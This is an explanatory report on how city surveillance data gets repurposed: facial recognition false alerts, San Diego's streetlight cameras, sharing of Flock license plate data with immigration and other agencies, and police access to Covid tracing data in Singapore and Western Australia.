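Suppose a city's cameras pick up one million faces a day, the watchlist holds 10,000 people, and 0.1% of searches produce a false alert. The system then sends out 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day. Now the city adds a second list of 10,000 people for a new purpose. The software compares each face with 20,000 templates instead of 10,000, so it has twice as many chances to hit on an accidental lookalike. The false alert rate roughly doubles, to 0.2%, and the city gets about 2,000 false alerts a day. (The exact rate is a hair lower, 1 − 0.999² = 0.1999%, because a few faces would resemble someone on both lists.)

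Britain's national measurement institute relies on the same rule of proportion in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The rule holds as long as the false alert rate is small. A longer list hardly affects the chance of recognizing someone who is on it. The laboratory had 401 volunteers walk past cameras in London and Cardiff, and compared the video with about 180,000 police custody photos. Scaled to the hypothetical city, its results look like this:

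| Threshold | Listed people recognized | False alerts a day, one list of 10,000 | False alerts a day, two lists of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 670 | 1,330 |
| 50 | 92% | 290 | 580 |
| 55 | 89% | 95 | 190 |
| 60 | 87% | 30 | 55 |

These figures are rough, especially in the lower rows, because the laboratory saw 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45 and only two at 60. But they show how a city could add a second list without getting more false alerts. Raising the threshold by 3.5 points halves the false alerts, which would return them to their level before the city added the list. The software would then miss one or two more of every hundred listed people who walk past, so detectives looking for murderers would lose a few matches because the city had started looking for quarantine breakers.

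The 0.1% in the example is on the high side for current software. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests staying below that level. Earlier versions of software from the Japanese firm NEC produced about one false match per 1,000 faces on lists of 2,000 to 4,000, according to Computer Weekly, and a later version produced one per 6,000 on a list of 10,000. London's Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, or three false alerts per million, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

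The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists mostly sessions with no false alerts, on watchlists of around 17,000 to 18,700 people. On April 23, outside a station on Tottenham Court Road, the cameras picked up an estimated 55,970 faces and the system sent 14 alerts, none of which officers recorded as false. These sessions are close to a best case because police choose the spot and set up the cameras for facial recognition. A camera that looks down from a lamppost or a doorway will usually get worse pictures, so the false-alert rate for an old traffic camera with a new watchlist is probably between London's and the example's.

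The extra false alerts would also affect some groups more than others. At a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 1,900 people overall, but about one in 375 Black women. Doubling the list doubles both rates, which widens the gap between them. In London, eight out of ten false alerts involved Black people, though the police said the sample was too small to show a real difference.

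The second list costs money too, mostly for staff. If an operator needs a minute to check each alert, 1,000 more alerts a day mean about 17 more hours of work, or two extra operators. New cameras cost much more. When San Diego later bought 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers, it expected to pay about $3.5 million at the start and $2 million a year, according to Cities Today, or about $7,000 per camera at the start and $4,000 per camera each year.

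Giving cameras the ability to recognize anything is a separate expense, and it isn't always small. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham is spending £3 million to add AI functions to 500 cameras, according to *Council plans to wire AI surveillance into 500 CCTV cameras* (2026), a post by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. If all the money goes to those cameras, the upgrade costs £6,000 each, about as much as San Diego's new cameras. The borough had spent £5.4 million over four years on the program that brought its network to more than 2,500 cameras, according to Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *New CCTV technology to help Met Police fight crime* (2025). Moscow spread the expense over far more cameras. Its contract for the recognition system covered 258 servers and 16 graphics processors, for a network that had facial recognition on 105,000 cameras by February 2020.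 Repurposing is therefore cheap mainly for the second and later uses. The first can be expensive, and a city that has paid for it has a reason to look for more.

### Searching video that already exists

Retrospective search can start from an unknown face or a known one. In the first kind, described by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), police compare a still image of a stranger with a database of reference photos to identify them. In the second, police search stored video for every appearance of a known person. To make this quick, the software calculates a template for each face as it passes and stores it with the time and the camera. Because it does this even for people nobody was looking for, police can later search for someone who was not of interest when the camera recorded them.

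This second kind of search suited the epidemic well. Artyom Kukharenko of NtechLab, the main developer of Moscow's system, told ABC News that police could use it to trace an infected person's movements over the previous days, and that a search took under ten seconds. A fast search can still be inaccurate. Andrei Kaganskikh, the journalist who found searches of Moscow's cameras for sale, bought one on himself in 2019. The seller sent around 200 pictures, for which the system gave a certainty of 67%. Many of the people in them looked like him, but none was him.

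Software can index clothing, vehicles and behavior in a similar way. It detects each person or vehicle in the video and stores a short description, such as a red jacket, a white van or a direction of travel, with the time and place. A detective can then search the descriptions instead of watching hours of footage. The coded vehicle data from San Diego's streetlights was a crude index of this kind, and it lasted longer than the video.

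In older systems, an engineer had to decide in advance which categories to index. Newer general-purpose models, trained on pictures with their captions, turn images and sentences into lists of numbers that the software can compare directly. An operator can type "man with a blue umbrella getting into a taxi", and the software ranks the stored images by how well they match. Operators can therefore put the system to a new use by typing a new sentence, without adding a function or category, and a council that approved the software for finding stolen cars may never learn what else people have searched for.

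Software that analyzes behavior can be repurposed just as easily. In 2020 NtechLab hoped to add silhouette analysis to Moscow's system so that it could detect large gatherings and people standing too close together. That is a health measure during an epidemic, but the same software would also detect a rally.

### San Diego's streetlights, 2016 to 2020

San Diego's streetlights acquired their police use without any recognition software. Detectives needed only stored video and a way to retrieve it.

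In 2016, about two years into a downtown pilot of its sensors, General Electric offered San Diego a $30 million loan to install them citywide. The city would repay the loan over 13 years from its energy savings. Voice of San Diego reported that the hearings lasted only a few minutes and that council members mostly discussed the interest rate and maintenance. On December 13 the council unanimously approved the contract for efficient lamps in about 8,600 streetlights and sensors on about 4,200 of them.

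A careful reader of the documents could have learned that the system included video. One page listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" alongside "Pedestrian Planning" and "Parking". According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office, the price schedule also included a service that offered "access to media such as photos and video". Councilman Chris Cate remembered the cameras coming up at a briefing, where he was told that another company held the data and the police could not access the raw footage. Another company did hold the data, but the police soon gained access to the footage.

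Under the contract, San Diego owned the video and audio, along with the code that the lights made from them, while GE Current owned the analysis it derived from the code. City ownership addressed the worry that a company might sell the footage, but it also meant that one city department could ask another for it. In November 2019, when the police had been using the video for over a year, the City Attorney's Office told the council that nothing in the contract required the city to keep any video.

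San Diego police began to realize what the streetlights could do in 2017 but did not ask for footage until August 2018, after a fatal shooting in the Gaslamp Quarter. Officers had stopped a 24-year-old man in a taxi as he fled and booked him on suspicion of murder. The next day, officers looking for video noticed a camera in a streetlight at the intersection. Its footage showed that the man who died had attacked the suspect first, with a folding sidewalk sign. Prosecutors concluded that the suspect had acted in self-defense and dropped the homicide charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019). A first use that cleared a suspect is hard to object to, which probably helped the practice take hold. Jeffrey Jordon, the police lieutenant who oversaw the program, said he was "hooked" from then on.

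By August 2019 police had viewed streetlight video in more than 140 investigations, and they judged it crucial in roughly 40% of them. Some of the cases support that judgment. After a stabbing in June 2019, detectives had little more than the suspect's first name. The streetlight cameras had recorded the whole attack, and a search for the name in a police database eventually led to his identity, according to the City of San Diego. After a fatal crash, the driver at fault blamed the other driver, whose wife had died, but the footage showed who had run the red light. Of the first 246 cases in which police sought video, 79 were traffic incidents and 44 were homicides or attempted homicides.

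The list also included 11 vandalism cases and one of illegally dumped concrete. Jordon had told council members in June 2019 that the department wanted to limit use of the footage to the most serious crimes. When Voice of San Diego asked about the smaller cases, he replied that the vandalism had caused more than $100,000 in damage and that the concrete had been dumped near an FBI parking structure. He did not respond when asked to define "serious" more clearly.

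The San Diego Police Department's *Intelligent Streetlights* (2019), the department's own procedure, makes the severity of a crime one of several considerations but does not list which offenses qualify. A program manager selected by the police chief decides whether a request is appropriate. The procedure also requires a log, which the public can obtain on request. Officers could therefore go from investigating murders to investigating dumped concrete without breaking a rule, and the log helped outsiders see that they had.

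Most residents learned of the cameras in early 2019, more than two years after the vote, when local reporters wrote about them and officials held a meeting at a public library to explain them. Cate and another councilman who had voted for the project, Scott Sherman, said they did not know the police were using the footage until Voice of San Diego contacted them. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, conceded that the city could have done better at "communicating the change to the public and to the policymakers".

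In late January 2020, a council committee rejected the city's proposed streetlight policy as too narrow and asked for an ordinance covering all surveillance technology. Goodman and Paul recount that police accessed the streetlights at least 35 times in five days around the Black Lives Matter protests that spring, partly to investigate vandalism and looting.

By then the original purpose had nearly disappeared. The journalist Jesse Marx reports in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* that the city never produced the public data it had promised and that maintenance cost more than the energy savings. App developers did have access to the lights' coded data, so the complaint may be that nobody turned it into anything useful. VICE's *Streetlight Spy Cameras Have Led to a Massive Privacy Backlash* reports that in 2020 only the police were using the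 streetlights.

The contract expired in June 2020, and the council soon blocked further funding. The city had installed the sensors to study traffic, but Ubicquia, the Florida company that had taken over the system, offered to keep the police connected for free even after the sensors stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. Mayor Kevin Faulconer accepted. The police department was reportedly willing to pay $7 million to run the network itself for a few years.

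After more protests, Faulconer ordered the cameras off in September until the council passed an ordinance, according to KPBS's *Under Pressure From Privacy Advocates, San Diego Mayor Shuts Down Streetlight Cameras*. His spokesman told Wray (2020), in *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation*, that the lights could no longer transmit data. But Voice of San Diego found that the cameras, which shared a power supply with the lamps, were still recording a month later. Ubicquia's chief executive wrote that the company had not designed the units with a software switch to turn off the cameras, but could write one. He later told officials he would do so once the city had paid for earlier work. Police and prosecutors could still get footage with a warrant if they downloaded it by hand within five days, Marx reports.

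### Functions that come with the camera

San Diego's detectives came across the video almost by accident, but buyers of newer cameras are offered a choice of surveillance functions. *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, an August 2026 investigation by Wilson and Dathan, describes cameras that British councils are installing, which often have facial recognition built in. Manufacturers also market them as able to detect weapons, trespassing and "aggressive behaviour". Users choose which functions to switch on, and some councils that have such cameras have not yet used the facial recognition.

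Two councils in the north of England have enabled facial recognition on their cameras, and neither consulted the public first. North Tyneside runs it on 193 cameras and adds people to its watchlist when the local police ask. Preston has enabled it on 130 cameras but says only one has a watchlist. That camera is inside the center where residents go for help with welfare benefits, and it looks for people banned from the town hall. If Preston's account is right, its street cameras need only a watchlist to start looking for people too.

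Hammersmith and Fulham plans the same change for a network that is already in place. The new functions planned for its 500 cameras include tracking vehicles and detecting falls and "aggressive" behavior. In September 2025 the council also announced live facial recognition at ten busy locations, but eleven months later it told Wilson and Dathan that those cameras were not yet operating. Khrulev's two or three days apply to a system that already works, and a city can take much longer to get one working.

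Hong Kong officials have been open about adding new uses to street cameras. Police began installing cameras across the city in 2024 under a program called SmartView. In July 2025, they said they would activate facial recognition once their "backend" was ready, and that officers could then enter a face and check whether any camera had captured it, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). By October 2025, the authorities were using AI to monitor crowds and read license plates. The security chief, Chris Tang, told lawmakers that the technology "will naturally be applied to people", according to The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025).

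RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026) reported that the following February the police chief still only hoped to start using facial recognition that year or the next. Of the about 11,000 cameras in use at the end of 2025, the police had installed 5,000, and the other 6,000 came from other government departments.

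## How city data reaches outside agencies

A city's surveillance system can gain a new use without any change to its cameras, software or watchlists if its data is shared and someone new starts searching it. The best-documented cases involve the license plate readers that Flock Safety supplies to American towns. Towns typically bought them to find stolen cars and catch burglars, and still use them for that. But police in other states, and for a time federal agents, could search the same records for their own reasons.

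Flock, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, first supplied homeowners' associations. By August 2026, about 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies were customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. Volunteers who map Flock's cameras estimate that there are more than 100,000.

### What the cameras record and who can search it

Flock's software records each passing vehicle's plate, make, color and visible details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, along with the time and place. The records go into a database that Flock manages. Until August 2026, Flock kept records for 30 days by default, and it has since cut the default for new customers to seven. Officers can look up a plate to see where a car has been, or add the plate to a hotlist, which is a watchlist for plate readers.

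Each Flock Safety customer's cameras form a network, and the network's administrator chooses who else can search it. *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, lists the options. A police department can keep its data to itself or share it with named agencies, all agencies within a certain distance, or all agencies in its state. It can also join National Lookup, a pool whose members can search one another's cameras across the country, but only for a complete license plate number. Langley wrote that Flock built the pool for cases such as trafficking and missing persons.

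By default a department shares nothing, as Ron Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator from Oregon, acknowledges in an otherwise very critical letter to Langley. But Flock told Wyden's staff in August 2025 that 75% of its police customers had joined National Lookup. One likely reason is that a department could search the pool only if it added its own cameras. A chief who joins to get other towns' data can easily overlook what the department is giving away. Sinclair (2025) reports that Troy Smithmeyer, the police chief of SeaTac, Washington, explained the feature to his city council as a way to follow a suspect across state lines. Another chief said he had not known that his department was in the pool at all, according to Security Management.

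To find a car, an officer types in the plate and a reason, and the software simultaneously checks every network open to that officer. Police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 networks sharing data with them, but their log contained searches covering up to 6,511 networks, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Membership in National Lookup would explain the gap. An agency joins by ticking one checkbox, but the records the center obtained did not show whether Renton had done so. Every search also leaves an entry in the log of each network it covered, and reporters and researchers discovered most of the outside uses by requesting those logs.

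### Searches for immigration enforcement

In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that local police around the country were searching Flock's cameras on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. ICE had no contract with Flock. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* relies on police records from Danville, Illinois, of outside searches that reached the town's cameras. More than 4,000 were for a federal agency or had a possible immigration focus. These searches ran from June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. Officers had typed reasons such as "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT", and every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Donald Trump returned to office in January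 2025.

Illinois police broke a 2023 state law that forbids operators of plate readers to share data for enforcing immigration or abortion laws. The law also requires operators to get a written declaration from every out-of-state agency that it will not use the data that way. Adams (2025) points out in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law has no specific penalties. Fourteen Illinois departments that published their sharing partners listed 551 agencies outside the state. Since January 2024, Flock had required outside agencies to attest on screen that they would comply with the law before they searched Illinois cameras. If that feature worked, the agencies whose officers typed "immigration" had already agreed not to search for that purpose.

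The law was less clear in Washington State. Its Keep Washington Working law bars police from dedicating local resources to civil immigration enforcement, but in 2025 the state had no law on plate readers. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. University of Washington researchers concluded that this almost certainly broke the law, because a Washington officer was doing the work. They also found thousands of immigration searches by officers in other states. Washington officers had only left a sharing setting on in those cases, and it is uncertain whether that counts as dedicating resources.

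In much of the country, no rule stops outside agencies from searching local camera data for immigration enforcement. In January 2026, police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, who usually protect animals and investigate boating offenses, ran 38 searches for reasons marked "immigration". Each covered more than 5,000 Flock camera networks. The searches appear in the log of Ball State University in Indiana, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of the commission's officers in 287(g), a federal program that gives state and local police some immigration powers. Flock replied that its software blocks such searches where state law forbids cooperation with immigration authorities, and that elsewhere its customers decide. By that account the searches were lawful,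 though the people who bought cameras for an Indiana campus probably did not expect Florida wildlife officers to search them.

Florida is an extreme case, but the practice is common. By August 2026, police in more than 2,300 departments were assisting ICE, and Giaritelli (2026) notes in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that this can include sharing Flock data. In *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Maass (2026) raises the possibility that hotlists offer another route, which would need no search because the cameras check every passing car against them.

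Towns had some warning. In 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described how ICE used a license plate database run by Flock's competitor Motorola (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*).

### An abortion and a protest

On May 9, 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's networks nationwide and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, which protects access to abortion. In a June statement, Langley gave the sheriff's explanation that the woman had ended her pregnancy herself and left home, her family feared she was hurt, and deputies were looking for her as a missing person. She turned up safe in Dallas, and nobody charged her. Flock added that it had audited all searches and found no credible case of police using the system to find women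 seeking health care.

Records that emerged later do not fit that explanation well. The deputies had been conducting a "death investigation" and had consulted prosecutors about charging the woman, and the records contain no mention of concern for her safety, according to the ACLU. Her relatives may still have been worried without anyone writing it down, but a missing-person search would not ordinarily involve asking prosecutors about charges.

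Whether the search was legal depends on why deputies were looking for the woman. Illinois prohibits sharing plate data to enforce abortion laws, which probably made the search illegal if she was a suspect but did not apply if she was a missing person. The software returned the same locations for the plate number in either case. Adams reports that the state began auditing Flock after hearing that outside police had used the system to look for her.

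The evidence on protests is thinner. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System*, published in June 2025, reports that a California police department searched the cameras in connection with an "immigration protest". It is unclear from that phrase whether officers were looking for a person suspected of violence or a list of who attended. California's plate reader law restricts which agencies can receive data, so it did not prevent a California department from making this search. This evidence shows nothing as systematic as the watchlists of protesters that Moscow police built, but a plate reader near a rally would record the cars of the people attending whether or not police were interested in them yet.

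### Federal agencies with their own access

Local police ran searches for ICE, and other federal agencies searched Flock's cameras directly. Flock had assured police customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access, but in August 2025 the Denver television station 9News found that Customs and Border Protection, which is part of the department, did have access. The agency regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. A few days after the 9News report, Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, admitted that Flock had run pilots with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, also part of the department, and that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate. He said the pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl, and that Flock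 had paused them.

Flock later told Wyden's staff that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had also taken part. It said the border agency had run about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations 175. The University of Washington researchers describe thousands of Border Patrol searches in their state's logs between May and August 2025. Both may be right, because one nationwide search leaves an entry in many logs. If 200 searches had each reached all 17 Washington agencies whose data the Border Patrol searched, they would have left 3,400 entries. The reasons in those logs included drug trafficking and money laundering but also "immigration", and many were as vague as "targeting". The pilots' stated purpose also gave little assurance, because the agencies' priorities were shifting. By the time of the report, Homeland Security Investigations had reportedly moved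 some 90% of its investigators to deportation work.

At least eight Washington agencies had apparently shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol, which also searched the data of at least ten others that had not. Flock Safety maintains in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it never shares data without the customer's knowledge or permission. The dispute may be about what a department agrees to when it joins a data-sharing pool. A department that ticked the National Lookup box in 2023 agreed to share with the other members, and Flock could then admit new ones. Flock can regard that as permission, while the police chief can truthfully say that nobody asked about the Border Patrol.

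In Illinois, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that the border agency's access to license plate data directly violated the 2023 law. Flock disagreed. Whether access is legal under that law depends on why someone wants the data, and Giannoulias did not say that the agency had been looking for immigration information, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025). Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that a few weeks later his office found the same agency had access to plate data from Forest Park. That system came from Motorola, so the problem is not limited to Flock.

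California's law is easier to apply because it depends on who receives the data. Agencies can share data only with other public agencies, which the state attorney general interpreted in 2023 to mean only those in California. Even so, the law failed in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley. When the council approved the license plate cameras in May 2024, police said they would help with car break-ins and home burglaries, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Federal agencies improperly accessed city's Flock camera data* (2026). Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reports that California agencies could search the data only if they accepted the city's policies, which ruled out immigration enforcement.

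In January 2026 the City of Mountain View disclosed that Flock had turned on nationwide searching for one camera without the police department's permission or knowledge. Federal agencies searched that camera's data from August to November 2024. They included offices of the firearms bureau, two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area, but not ICE. Flock had kept no records for the period and could not determine whether anyone had obtained information about a car. The city also found that a statewide search function had been working outside the controls it had set. The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization* reports that police turned off all 30 cameras in February. The breach was small, but it happened despite clear state law and city policy because police did not know the setting was on.

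In *Javorsky v. Flock Group*, a class action filed in California on November 25, 2026, the plaintiffs allege that out-of-state agencies searched San Francisco's police data more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025 (Richards, 2026, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*). No court has tested the claim. If the figure is correct, most of those searches were probably nationwide ones that happened to include San Francisco, so the total reflects how widely the city's data was available rather than how many people were looking for it. One plaintiff reports no longer driving to protests.

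Some federal access did not depend on sharing settings. In August 2025 the news site Unraveled Press reported that a federal drug agent had run searches with the login of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The log would have attributed those searches to a local officer. The detective confirmed that members of a drug task force commonly used his credentials, according to a letter to the Federal Trade Commission from Senator Wyden's office (2025). Flock did not require a second proof of identity at login until August 2026.

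### Why a city cannot enforce its own purpose

A plate reader database can verify who is searching it but not why. When an officer from another agency runs a search, the city sees only the reason the officer typed. If that reason is false or vague, the city cannot inspect the agency's case file, question the officer or discipline anyone. It can stop sharing data with the agency, but by then the officer has the locations and can pass them on by phone.

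The risk of misuse grows with the number of agencies that have access. If a town shares its camera data with 5,000 agencies and 99% of them respect its rule against immigration searches, each of the other 50 can still search all of its cameras. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that the weakest policy in a wide network governs the data in it. He also thought that choices about sharing are often made by default, and that "consent on paper is not the same as a decision in fact". Dayton, Ohio, for example, shared its data for immigration enforcement apparently by accident, according to a 404 Media report quoted by Techdirt.

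Flock responds that customers own their data and decide who can use it. Lawyers who have reviewed Flock's contracts say the contracts do not clearly define ownership, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). Even undisputed ownership would not solve the problem, since San Diego owned its streetlight video and the video was still put to new uses. A town needs a way to refuse individual searches, but under the 2025 sharing settings it could mostly only block an agency entirely.

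Sharing does help to solve crimes, so limiting it has a drawback. Langley's June statement cites a Michigan case in which local police and Homeland Security Investigations used the cameras to arrest seven people over child sex trafficking. *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* (Langley, 2026) reports that Flock's technology supported more than a million criminal cases in 2025 and helped police find over 10,000 missing people. These are the company's own figures, and they count cases in which police used the cameras, including any they would have solved without them. They also do not separate a town's searches of its own cameras from nationwide searches. The figures are therefore a reasonable argument for having plate readers but a weaker one for letting thousands of agencies search them.

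Flock also argues that misuse is rare. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, told Wyden that credible allegations across 6,000 communities were statistically negligible, Hansen-White (2025) reports. This might be true of officers who broke their own department's rules, but it leaves out searches like those by Florida's wildlife police, which followed the rules where the officers worked but went against what the towns that supplied the data expected. The search logs can't show how common misuse is either. According to Wyden, in a set of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, more than 14% listed only "investigation" as the reason, with no case number, so about 1.6 million searches could not be classified from the log.

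### What the new settings have changed

Flock's first technical response was a keyword filter that leaves a protected state's cameras out of a search if the officer's stated reason contains a word associated with immigration or abortion. Flock introduced the filter in Illinois in June 2025 and soon extended it to California, Colorado, Washington and Oregon. Oregon had no statewide policy on plate readers, according to an announcement by Wyden republished by Capitol Releases, so the filter there was a concession from the company rather than a way of enforcing state law.

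A filter of this kind blocks searches that officers describe honestly. This has some value, since thousands of officers did so before anyone was paying attention. But now that officers know a search marked "ICE" will be blocked or draw a reporter's attention, they have a reason to write something else. Wyden, who had negotiated the Oregon filter, concluded within three months that it was easy to circumvent and advised towns to remove the cameras.

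The change to federal access is stronger because it depends on who the user is. In August 2025 Flock put federal users in a separate category and said it would no longer include them in statewide or nationwide searches. It resumed work with federal agencies in 2026 on new terms. *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) says that a federal agency cannot see a local department in the system unless the department turns on a setting that is off by default. The agency must then request access, and the department must accept. Departments in California and Virginia stay hidden from federal agencies regardless of their settings. If Flock's software works as described, a department can no longer give the Border Patrol access by joining a pool. Flock says it has no contracts with ICE or other Homeland Security agencies, but it also says it cannot discuss certain law enforcement contracts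 publicly, so outsiders cannot fully verify its account.

None of that affects a local officer who searches on ICE's behalf. Florida's wildlife police made their 38 searches five months after Flock removed federal users from the lookups. Flock announced a change more relevant to this problem in August 2026. By then, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras that year, according to Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*. Flock said customers would be able to choose which types of offense outside agencies can search their cameras for. A town could allow searches for stolen vehicles and violent crime but block immigration searches. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, adds that by the end of the year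 every police search will need a case code, except in emergencies.

Offense filtering now lets a town specify the purposes for which outside agencies may search its data, and it will probably stop most officers who see nothing wrong with an immigration search and label it as one. It still depends on the outside officer to choose the true offense. A case code helps the officer's own supervisor check that choice, but the town whose cameras supplied the data still cannot open the case. Departments also have to decide to use the filter, which is a lot to expect of those that did not know they were sharing data.

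Limiting sharing to the same state is simpler and removes thousands of possible users at once. The limit seems to have worked for police in Olympia and Mount Vernon, whose logs covered seven months and recorded no immigration or Border Patrol searches. The University of Washington researchers found only one other agency with no such searches, the Kittitas County sheriff, and thought that all three shared only within the state. But their own table lists out-of-state organizations among the county's sharing partners, and the county's log covered a single month. Immigration searches still appeared in the log of the Lynnwood police, who listed no partners outside the state.

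But this limit cannot stop a neighboring department from helping ICE. The Yakima County search on ICE's behalf reached the cameras of at least ten other Washington agencies. The California class action alleges that in April 2025 the state's highway patrol ran a search on ICE's behalf that reached the databases of 845 California agencies. In Florida the limit would be nearly useless, since the governor's office says that every state law enforcement agency has a 287(g) agreement with ICE.

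## Pandemic tracking data under different laws

Governments that tracked infections during the Covid-19 pandemic promised that health officials would use the data only to find people who might have caught the virus. Police in some of these places soon wanted it for criminal cases. The police wanted similar records for similar reasons but under different laws, so the programs amount to a rough natural experiment. Most of the systems were national or state ones, but a city that promises to use its sensors for a single purpose has the same choice about how to back that promise.

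### Singapore: a promise with no law behind it

Singapore's TraceTogether was a phone app, and later also a wearable token, that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been close by, but not where they were. Each device kept its own encrypted record for 25 days, and the health ministry received it only if the owner tested positive. In a June 2020 answer to Parliament, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programs, said the data "is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, Balakrishnan, 2020).

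No law exempted TraceTogether data from Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, confirmed on January 4, 2021 that police could obtain the data, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021). A day later Balakrishnan told Parliament, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021), "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

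Police had by then asked for the data once, after a murder in May 2020. They learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Tan, 2021), a speech that closed the debate on a new law. Parliament passed the law in February 2021, and it took effect on March 1.

The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) lets public agencies use the data only for contact tracing, except when police are investigating one of seven categories of serious offense, which include murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. An official who uses the data for anything else risks a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The limits apply "despite any other written law", so officials cannot use section 20 to get around them, and anyone who receives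 an unlawful order for the data may refuse it. Ministers cannot change the list of offenses without Parliament.

When a United Nations expert on privacy cited TraceTogether as an example of "surveillance creep", Singapore's ambassador objected in *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (Bhatia, 2021) that the new law had narrowed what police could do. That is correct compared with the Criminal Procedure Code, but the law widened the permitted uses compared with what Balakrishnan had told Parliament. Before January 2021, police use of the data was creep in Koops's sense, since nobody in government had acknowledged it, apparently because the responsible minister had not noticed that it was possible.

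Police never asked for the data again, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022). This is weak evidence that the new law restrained them, because they had made only one request when they could make as many as they liked, and the law would have allowed that request since it was for a murder case.

By February 2024 the government had shut the system down and deleted all its personal data except the data from the murder case, which police had obtained for a purpose the minister had ruled out. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence and they have to disclose it, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

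### Western Australia: check-ins at a murder scene

SafeWA, the state's check-in app, was more useful to detectives because it recorded places. A visitor to a café or stadium scanned a code at the door, and the app stored their name, phone number and email address with the venue and time. The state government launched it on November 25, 2020 and said it would keep the records for 28 days and use them only for contact tracing. From December 5, many venues had to ask for these details, and a visitor who refused risked a fine of up to A$50,000 or a year in prison.

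A week later, someone murdered Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth racetrack. On December 14 police obtained an order for the app's data under a law on business records, and on December 23 they received 1,639 check-ins from the track. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) reports that by late May 2021 police had applied for SafeWA data seven times and received it three times, covering more than 2,400 people. Besides the murder, they were investigating a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that left someone with a cut lip.

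None of this was illegal. The health department had to obey the orders, and its privacy policy had always allowed it to disclose information where a law required it. Morris and Bunn doubt that a visitor's check-in is a "business record", but the state's lawyers had advised that it was. Christopher Dawson, the police commissioner, was also the emergency coordinator who signed the directions that made check-ins compulsory.

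In March 2021 the head of the health department warned Dawson that police use of the data could undermine public confidence in the app. The premier, Mark McGowan, later told the state parliament that the government had tried to negotiate. According to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*, the police declined to stop, and the commissioner advised McGowan that officers may lawfully access any information unless a law expressly forbids it.

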